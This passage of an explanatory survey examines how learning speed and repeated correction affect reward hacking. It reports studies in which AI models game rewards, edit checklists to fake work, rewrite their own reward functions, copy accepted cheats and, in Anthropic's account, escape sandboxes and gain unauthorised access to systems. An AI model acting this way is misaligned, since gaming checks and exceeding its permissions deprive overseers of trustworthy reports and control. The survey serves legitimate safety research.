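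In the smaller model's run with the judge and no penalty, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. A developer could watch for this rise without knowing the true reward. But it would not be a reliable warning sign by itself, because the gradient norm also rose after each reference reset, when the policy was improving.

The runs with the gradient penalty used a learning rate of 0.000005, and the others used 0.000003. On the mathematics tasks, the researchers tried both rates with the gradient penalty and with no penalty, and chose the higher rate only for the gradient penalty, so a higher rate alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But they don't report trying the higher rate with the KL penalty on these tasks, so part of the gap between 55.5 and 67.8 percent could come from the learning rate.

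Their results on a chat task also count against the idea that faster training always leads to more exploitation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from three different starting points with each penalty, stopping each run when its win rate peaked. The runs with the gradient penalty took 22, 9 and 17 minutes, while those with the KL penalty took 30, 41 and 20. The gradient penalty runs also won more comparisons with reference answers each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Every run in their sweep of learning rates on this task used one of the two penalties, so the sweep could not isolate the effect of the learning rate on hacking without a penalty.

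The theory applies only loosely to language models. It assumes that outputs vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, whereas a language model outputs separate words. It also assumes that similar outputs have similar true rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, also found that the penalty can make results worse with optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter, especially when training begins by gradually raising the learning rate.

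Ackermann and colleagues also warn that if a proxy has flat peaks in the wrong places, the penalty could encourage reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy reward with such peaks. But the image classifiers that relied on colour had found flat solutions that would be wrong if the designers wanted shape. The stopped car in the traffic simulation may be another example, because braking slightly harder or more gently would leave it in the same place and earn the same reward.

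## When the learner changes faster than its objective is corrected

Designers often revise an objective while a system is still learning from it. The harm done before each revision depends on how far the system moves in the meantime, and so on both its speed and the time between revisions. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the learner moving 1 unit a step has lost 1.08 of true value two steps past the peak, while the one moving 0.5 has lost 0.24, so doubling the speed more than quadrupled the loss. If the designer had corrected the fast learner's objective after one step instead of two, its loss would also have been only 0.24.

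### Repeated correction of an incomplete proxy

The omission theorem assumes that the designer writes one proxy and never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a designer who returns at regular intervals of length $\delta$. At each visit the designer looks at how the world has changed, then switches the machine off, keeps the proxy or replaces it. The proxy can still include only $J$ attributes at a time.

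Regular visits alone are not enough. However short the interval between them, a machine could slightly raise a named attribute and destroy a huge amount of an omitted one before the designer returns. The designer can guarantee no better than zero gain from such a machine, and only by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the named ones.

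The designer must also name the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resource). The machine then moves resources from less valuable uses to more valuable ones, so true utility rises along with the proxy. This holds only near the state the designer last saw, because sensitivities change as the attributes change. If the machine never moves faster than $\varepsilon$, it can travel at most $\varepsilon\delta$ in the interval $\delta$ between visits, and the guarantee requires every state within that distance to be close enough for this to hold. Only the product of speed and interval matters, so a machine that is twice as fast needs visits twice as often.

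In the recommender example from earlier, the resource limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so an attribute with value $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right pair for the proxy at the start, and they remain so until all four attributes reach 5. Suppose the designer visits just before that point and sees no reason to change anything.

| Rise in each named attribute before the next visit | Named attributes | Omitted attributes | True utility |
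|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

When the rise goes from 1 to 2, the loss increases from about 0.5 to 4, which wipes out all the machine's gains since the start. The damage is reversible in this model, because the same machine will restore diversity and well-being if the designer now names them instead.

The limit on speed gets tighter as the machine makes progress. In the proof, the guaranteed gain is proportional to the distance moved and to the gap in sensitivity between named and unnamed attributes, while the possible error grows with the square of the distance. As the gap closes, the safe distance shrinks, so if the machine keeps up its speed, the designer has to correct its objective more and more often. The guarantee ends once the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before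 the world reaches its best state. To guarantee the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must also assume that the machine leaves unnamed attributes unchanged, and the designer has to name the most and least sensitive attributes at every correction.

All of this requires the designer to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those the proxy leaves out. A recommender's designer who cannot see community well-being falling will not know when to switch. The model also assumes that the designer can respond without delay and that the machine does nothing to obstruct the correction.

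### Which side moves first

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine optimizes whatever proxy it has without accounting for how the designer will react, but people who face a decision rule often do consider the reaction. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a rule, such as loan applicants who open many credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier models had the institution choose a rule first and assumed that people responded instantly. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time, at different rates.

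Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. The slower side updates once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then updates $\tau$ times before the next epoch. If $\tau$ is large, the faster side has practically finished adapting before the slower side moves again. The slower side is therefore like a player who moves first, because the faster side responds fully to each of its choices. Zrnic and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the two sides end up at the equilibrium of the game in which the slower side leads.

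A spam filter illustrates the difference. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past the current version. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they need emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted.

Being slower can be an advantage, as one of their examples shows. An institution predicts an outcome from a feature, to which it gives a weight $\theta$, and people can shift the feature by an amount $\mu$ of at most $B$. If the feature has a variance of 1 and its correct weight is also 1, the institution's avoidable loss is

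$$\tfrac12\left[(1-\theta)^2+\mu^2\theta^2\right],$$

and people gain $\mu\theta$. Let $B=3$. If people are the faster side, they shift the feature by the full 3 whatever the weight is, so the institution does best with a weight of only 0.1. Its loss is 0.45, and people gain 0.3. If people are the slower side, they have to expect the institution to answer a shift of $\mu$ with a weight of $1/(1+\mu^2)$. Their best shift is then 1, the weight is 0.5, the institution's loss falls to 0.25 and people gain 0.5. Both sides do better because people hold back, which keeps the feature informative. When $B$ is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

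With logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse at the equilibrium where people are slower than the learner. In simulations with 50,000 epochs and a manipulation budget of 2, both sides did better with slower people when 10 or 50 percent of the population belonged to the positive class. At 90 percent, it made no difference which side was slower. These results don't hold for every game. In general, either side may prefer either position, but when one side's gain is the other's loss, being the faster side is never worse.

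People can exploit a learner's fast response if they can predict it. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on. The drivers were slower than the algorithm and profited from its quick reaction.

In training, the policy corresponds to the people and the designer to the institution. A policy usually makes many updates between revisions of its proxy, so the designer is the slower side and should choose each proxy assuming that the policy will exploit it fully. Revising the proxy more often than the policy updates would make the designer the faster side, but the benefit in the regression example came from people's restraint. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no counterpart to that restraint, because each update raises the current reward even if the designer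 is about to change it.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy with foresight would do instead. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model.) They consider a reward model that retrains almost to completion between policy updates, which makes the policy the slower side. A foresighted policy would maximise the current reward plus a term for the effect of its own outputs on the next reward model. In a simplified version, the extra term for an output $y$ is

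$$-\bigl(r(y)-U(y)\bigr)\,\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the current score, $U$ is the true value, and the last factor measures how strongly retraining on $y$ would change its score. An output that the reward model overrates loses reward, because its score is about to fall.

Standard training leaves this term out. Gauthier and colleagues show that the policy can then settle on outputs the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those outputs can reinforce the errors, which they call *alignment collapse*. In a small simulation with 4,000 rounds of retraining, the standard policy approached the true optimum and then drifted away, while a policy trained with the extra term reached the optimum. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective, and a larger reward model could improve the standard policy substantially. Frequent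 correction therefore helps little if the reward model still can't represent what it was missing.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the extra term and had another model compare the answers to 817 questions. The foresighted version won 440 comparisons, lost 256 and tied 121, but it had an unrealistic advantage because the extra term used the judgements of the model that stood in for people. A version that estimated the term from successive reward models won only 242, lost 201 and tied 374. Foresight can also be harmful, because in its exact form the term also rewards outputs that would push the next reward model towards overrating them, which is roughly what the drivers did to the pricing algorithm.

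### Retraining the reward model

Well before language models made the problem common, researchers knew that a reward model can go out of date. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned from the reward model. All three processes ran at the same time.

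For comparison, the researchers also collected all the judgements at the beginning, simulating them from the true score. The number of judgements was about the same, but the results were poor. The early clips showed a beginner's play, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

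Christiano and colleagues based the rate of judgements on the agent's experience, halving it each time the number of time steps doubled. Each doubling therefore brought roughly the same number of new judgements. An agent that played twice as many frames per hour would need people to work twice as fast to keep to this schedule. The researchers could follow it only approximately with real people, and they attribute one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

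Developers of language models now often repeat the whole cycle of collecting preferences on the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

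In the first round, the large reward model's score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model still scored above zero at that divergence. The gap between the small and large reward models' scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the preferences from every round so far gave the best results. Using only the latest preferences, or a sample from all rounds, worked less well, but both were much better than a single round.

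A better reward model did not always improve the policy. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round worked most reliably. Policies carried over from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then their answers varied so little that training had little left to select from. Blending the weights of the old and new policies helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. An accurate correction can therefore come too late for the policy to use. Wolf and colleagues kept the number of steps per round fixed, so their experiment does not show whether more frequent retraining would have prevented the damage.

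Repeated retraining may not converge when predictions change the data they are meant to predict, as *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows. For example, suppose the average outcome is $1+\epsilon\theta$ when the current prediction is $\theta$, and each retraining sets the new prediction to that average. If $\epsilon=0.5$, the predictions go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. If $\epsilon=1.5$, they go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. More generally, retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

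In RLHF, the reward model makes the predictions and the policy produces the data. A small change in the reward model can lead to a very different best policy, so Wolf and colleagues conclude that the condition of a weak response generally fails. A policy that moves further between retrainings can respond more strongly, so faster learning probably makes convergence less likely unless retraining speeds up too. Even convergence would not prove success, because a policy and its evaluator often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey.

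### Corrections every five updates

Corrections can also come much more often than once per round. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 updates on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. Every five updates, a separate language model checked 32 of the latest 512 rollouts for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every rollout against the current list, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5. Both steps ran in the background, so training did not have to pause.

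The researchers measured the true objective with a separate benchmark for each task. The scales of the two benchmarks differ.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

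With the reward model alone, the proxy reward rose throughout while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Eventually, about 60 percent of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties raised the benchmark peak and reduced the decline, but slightly lowered the proxy reward. *Cooper* (2025) likewise reports that updating a reward model during training counters the hacking that occurs with a static one.

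These experiments compared frequent correction with none, so they do not show how frequent correction needs to be. The limit of one new penalty per five updates allows at most 40 in a run of 200 updates, and the counselling run used 20. If a policy picked up new habits faster than penalties were added, the number of unpenalized habits would keep growing. A higher learning rate might have that effect, but Baldo and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout.

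### Loopholes and repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a similar case, in which repairs to the training of its Claude models fell behind. Anthropic trains these models in many *environments*, each consisting of a task and a way of scoring it. Every new environment adds to the proxy objective and may contain a loophole.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated tools could flag suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each case, and loopholes and faulty set-ups began to appear faster than the company could fix them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking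 to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits and changed the environments. The same remedy worked best for Wolf and colleagues, and it depends on noticing the problem while a clean copy is still recent. If the model had made twice as many updates per day, the same three-day delay would have meant discarding twice as many updates.

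Review was too slow, and human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee would fail in such a case, however often the designer visited, because it requires the designer to recognise what is going wrong.

Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew to be hackable, to find out what unrepaired loopholes can lead to. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training did not go as far, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control contributed to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, though it does not regard cheating in training as the only cause.

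This is a company's account of its own problems, and it doesn't compare fast and slow learners. Repairs could not keep up with the number of new environments each month, and a slower learner might have picked up the same cheats from them. Greater capability may still widen the gap by slowing the repairs. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

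### Do faster learners reveal faults sooner?

However, a fast learner may also let its designers find flaws in the objective and start repairing them sooner. Christiano and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since the flaw in the Pong reward did not show in beginner-level play. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated training, data from the answers of over-optimised policies made later reward models more accurate. If neither learner had got far enough to exploit its proxy, both faults would have remained for a later, more capable system to find.

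But finding a fault sooner does not make people fix it faster. In the earlier example, an exploit starts in one rollout per thousand. Suppose designers notice it when it reaches 10 percent of rollouts, and a repair takes as long as 20 updates.

| Learning rate | Exploit noticed | Repair ready | Exploit's share at the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Update 72 | Update 92 | 29% |
| 0.2 | Update 36 | Update 56 | 60% |

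With the faster learner, the designers see the fault and finish the repair 36 updates earlier, but by the time they finish, the exploit has spread to most of its rollouts. Whether the earlier repair outweighs the wider spread depends on what the designers can undo. If they can return to a saved copy, as Anthropic did, they lose some training and gain an early warning. If the system has acted in the world and used up something the proxy omits, restoring the old weights will not bring it back.

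The reply also depends on people noticing a fault once it appears. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hack rewards, and that the company did not detect this until late in training. Even automatic detection lagged in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues. The share of responses that began with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until the method added a penalty for it, because the method can only detect a habit that already appears in the rollouts.

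Discovering faults also does not make the objective proportionally safer. Baldo and colleagues used the habits they had found to build about 15,000 new training pairs for the counselling reward model, which they added to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained model was about as accurate on the usual test as before, at 78.6 percent compared with 78.5. When they trained a new policy against it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, and the policy's new habits were mostly different from the old ones. Exposing the first set of faults sooner would have helped little here unless the designers could also keep up with the next set.

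## Fast adaptation through sampling, context and learning to learn

A trained system can change its behaviour within minutes while people are using it, often without any change to its weights. It may write many answers and return the one with the highest score, revise an answer after feedback, or copy another system's work. If the score or feedback omits something important, the same failures can appear, and designers have no pause between training updates in which they might inspect the policy and catch them.

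### Choosing the best of many answers

A system that returns the highest-scoring of several answers tends to return one whose score is too high. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the *winner's curse*, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect in best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used for one of their over-optimisation curves.

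Suppose we rank all the answers a model might give by their proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given answer. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$, the best of $n$ answers has an average true reward of

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

A different scorer is right about most answers but badly wrong about the top 10 percent. The true reward equals the rank up to rank 0.9, then falls linearly to zero at rank 1. The integral is then $9(1-0.9^n)/(n+1)$. The table also gives results for a scorer that goes wrong in the same way, but only in the top 1 percent.

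| Answers sampled | Average proxy rank of the winner | True reward, top 10% wrong | True reward, top 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Making the faulty region ten times smaller moves the best number of samples only from 4 to 14.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. This makes the best $n$ easy to find if some true rewards are available. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves

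$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where the left side is the slope of average true reward as $n$ increases. They apply the same idea to a softer kind of selection, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. The best $\lambda$ is the one at which proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected answers. If the correlation is still positive, sharper selection would help.

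One experiment used a scorer that was deliberately made wrong about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft selection earned around 10 percent more true reward than taking the top-scoring answer. Another experiment used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one. Where hacking appeared, tuning recovered the peak reward. Where a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. The method needs a trusted score for at least a sample of answers, so it cannot correct for something nobody has thought to measure.

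Faster sampling does harm here only if it raises $n$. If new hardware allows 40 samples instead of 4 in the same time per question, average true reward with the first scorer falls from 0.62 to 0.22.

### Feedback within a conversation

Feedback lets a model build on its earlier attempts instead of sampling afresh. In 2024 Alexander Pan, who had led the traffic experiments, and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement from simulated users. The tweets also became more toxic, and the engagement objective did not account for toxicity. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), by a different group led by Jane Pan, contrasts that side effect with a failure on the main objective.

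The task was to improve 23 college application essays. One copy of a model graded each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. People graded the same essays by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose and stayed high, while the human grades stalled and then dipped in the last round. A third copy, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave grades close to the human ones, so the inflated scores came from the conversation and not just from using a model as judge. The gap between model and human grades was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4, another case in which the more capable model did less harm.

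McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that models given feedback can find exploits they miss in independent attempts. In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make it look as if it had done work it hadn't. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. When the researchers showed the model its low reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again, it found the exploit in 2 percent of 512 conversations. The number of attempts alone can't explain that difference. More capable models found the exploit in fewer rounds and more often, in up to 97 percent of conversations. As in *ImpossibleBench*, however, no model could earn a high reward honestly.

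In two of three runs, the small model rewrote its own reward function, though very rarely, after fine-tuning on successful attempts from such conversations. It never did so when the training examples came from single attempts with the same budget of generated text. An exploit found in a conversation can therefore persist after the conversation ends if developers later train the model on the results.

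In most work on code optimisation, agents can raise their score by improving at the real task, but they still often raise it without doing so. In an earlier version of their study, Zhao and colleagues had agents repeatedly revise programs to improve a measured score. The score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8 percent of optimisations of graphics-chip code and 46.8 percent of those on a set of algorithm problems.

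Wrong feedback can also mislead a model. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, then showed models one failed test at a time. All six models they tried, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over successive revisions. Most often, the models concluded that they had misread the problem and rewrote correct programs to solve a different one, rather than hard-coding the wrong answer.

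GPT-5 tended to break a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then repair it when next given a correct one. Claude's errors accumulated more often. The researchers counted 879 hacked revisions for GPT-5 and 698 for Claude, but GPT-5's came from only 30 problems and Claude's from 57. A model that responds readily to the latest feedback may go wrong more often and still end up wrong on fewer problems, though these two models also differ in many other ways.

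Training a model to make better use of feedback can also make it more likely to follow bad feedback. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning on coding raised the number of hacking errors from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong test results to the training reduced the number to 85. With those examples, the model solved 50.5 percent of the altered problems after eight revisions, compared with 41.4 percent without them. But it did slightly worse on a separate set of ordinary problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

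### Weights, selection and prompts compared

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a paper from September 2026, compares three ways of optimising the same proxy: training the weights, selecting among samples, and rewriting a prompt that the system keeps for later use. It works through an exact example with five possible outputs and reports no new experiments with language models. The example represents training with a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and assumes that rewriting the prompt changes a single parameter that makes some outputs more common and others rarer.

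The paper follows each method as its budget grows. Trained policies reach a true reward of 0.67 before declining, selection reaches 0.68 and then declines almost to 0.10, and the prompt ends at 0.60, at its maximum setting. These end points depend on the budgets, so it is fairer to compare all three methods at the same average proxy reward, which the example's numbers also allow.

| Output | True reward | Proxy reward | Share at start | Trained weights | Best of 9 | Prompt |
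|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 30% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| E | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5% | 6% | 4% | 11% |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

So the routes can produce different true rewards for the same proxy gain. The prompt does worst here because its one dial can't raise the share of C, the best output, without raising the share of E even faster. The order is similar with a second proxy, which overrates the already common output A. At a proxy reward of about 0.87, true reward is 0.19 for the trained policy and 0.04 for the prompt. Selecting the best of only three samples gives a slightly higher proxy reward and a true reward of 0.10. All three true rewards are below the starting value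 of 0.31. But another choice of dial could have favoured the prompt, and the paper doesn't claim that real prompts work this way.

It does describe one real case, from a production system. Editing a prompt to imitate a judge model's vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules in which regulators or companies had later closed loopholes. They removed the fixes and asked a Qwen language model with 30 billion parameters for plans that would score well under the old rules. A simulator scored each plan. For airline tickets, where the score rewarded a cheap journey, one plan was to book a longer route and leave the plane at a stopover. The researchers also wrote 20 artificial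 sets of rules with planted loopholes, and rewrote these for fictional worlds.

Reinforcement learning and three methods that don't update weights each got the same number of rollouts. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Artificial rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| One large batch of samples | 54% | 44% | 61% |
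| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Prompts that evolve by mixing and mutation | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real rules, but not in the other two sets. Even on the real rules, it pulled ahead of evolving prompts only late. Its first plan covered 44 percent of known loopholes, compared with 43 percent for the first plan from evolving prompts. Liu and colleagues think weight updates help most when the search must continue after the easy loopholes have closed, whereas planted loopholes run out sooner.

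The study compared how many exploits each method found in the same number of rollouts, not at the same proxy reward. No one has yet tested in language models whether the methods do equal damage at equal proxy gain. The results are still evidence against treating frozen weights as a safeguard, since all three methods that leave the weights unchanged found at least 40% of the known loopholes in every set.

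### Copying between agents

Agents working in teams can also learn an exploit by reading each other's work. Vaid tested this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. All the agents had fixed weights.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed each member's last submission and labelled it accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4 percent cheated, compared with the 94 percent mentioned earlier for those whose file contained an accepted cheat. Exploits usually took dozens of updates to spread through reinforcement learning, but here a single example could be enough. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat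 raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

An example can give an agent a method, permission to use it, or both. Vaid's experiments suggest that permission accounts for much of the effect. When lone agents were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty file and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The cheating rate was 20 percent when an honest teammate's warning came before acceptance and 82 percent when it came after.

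The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. With no cheat in view, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Habits picked up in context mostly disappear with the context, unlike habits trained into the weights.

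Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted exploit does not always spread.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a simple condition for spread. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing programs from the previous agent. Let $\theta$ be the chance that it adopts a hack when exactly one of the programs contains it, and $u$ its success rate when none do. While hacks are rare, their share of passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

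$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

With five programs and a 10 percent chance of adoption, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 for an agent that solves 40 percent of problems, so hacks spread, and 0.625 for one that solves 80 percent, so they die out. As in the race during training, the exploit is less likely to spread when the agent solves more problems honestly, and more likely to spread when it learns more readily from examples.

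Models differ widely in that readiness. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Hu and colleagues showed models a teammate's trick for making failed tests count as passed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, used it in 52 percent of its submissions after three examples and 85 percent after ten, while GPT-5.5 did so in under 1 percent. But a test of first attempts alone would not have shown how often GPT-5.5 used the trick on retries. When it failed a problem and could try again with feedback from the tests, it used the trick on 15 percent of those problems after three examples and 25 percent after ten.

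### Learning to learn

*Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, adds an outer loop around the usual training process. The outer loop compares the learners that the inner loop trains and adjusts them or how they learn. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding an outer loop can lead learners to exploit a way of increasing reward that they otherwise ignore, even though the reward function stays the same.

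In one of their tests, a learner chooses on each turn whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more on that turn, but cooperating earns a full point more on the next. The researchers wanted the learner to consider only the present turn and therefore defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did. Cooperation is harmless here, but it represents any way of changing the future to make good scores easier to get.

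They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 points a turn, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The outer loop therefore copied the cooperators, and large populations often ended up cooperating, although nothing in the inner loop rewarded learners for planning ahead.

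Shorter intervals also produced more cooperation. They give the outer loop more updates for the same amount of inner training, so this result comes close to a test of the outer loop's speed. But an outer loop is not the only possible cause of cooperation, since Q-learning, a standard algorithm without one, ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

The researchers could largely prevent the unwanted cooperation by rotating learners through parallel copies of the game, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. Rotation worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where the proxy was accuracy at predicting users' clicks. The recommender could become more accurate by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. In the simulation, showing people a kind of article increased their interest in it, and people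 who disliked what they saw used the service less.

In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and its users changed faster. We would partly expect this from any faster learner on the same path. But the two kinds of training also differed at equal accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training had changed users less when accuracy was below 60 percent and more when it was above, so the faster learner did not simply reach the same state earlier. However, population-based training also altered what training selected for, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of faster learning.

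## Limiting how far and how fast a policy moves

Designers who distrust a proxy can limit how far training moves the policy, how much each update changes it, or how much reward it gains by going further. These brakes act differently, as the example with $x$ and $y$ shows. There the true value peaks at 4.24 when $x$ reaches 8, but a learner that maximises $x$ alone goes on to 10. Halving its steps only delays this. Suppose the designer instead charges for distance, so that the learner maximises

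$$x-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x-2)^2.$$

Once $x$ passes $2+1/\beta$, increasing it further adds more penalty than gain. With $\beta=1/6$, a fast learner and a slow one therefore both settle at 8. A proxy that stops rising at 8 would have the same effect. Either way, the designer has to know where to set the limit. With $\beta=1/8$ the learner still reaches 10, and with $\beta=1/3$ it stops at 5, where the true value is only 3.65.

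### A charge on distance

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

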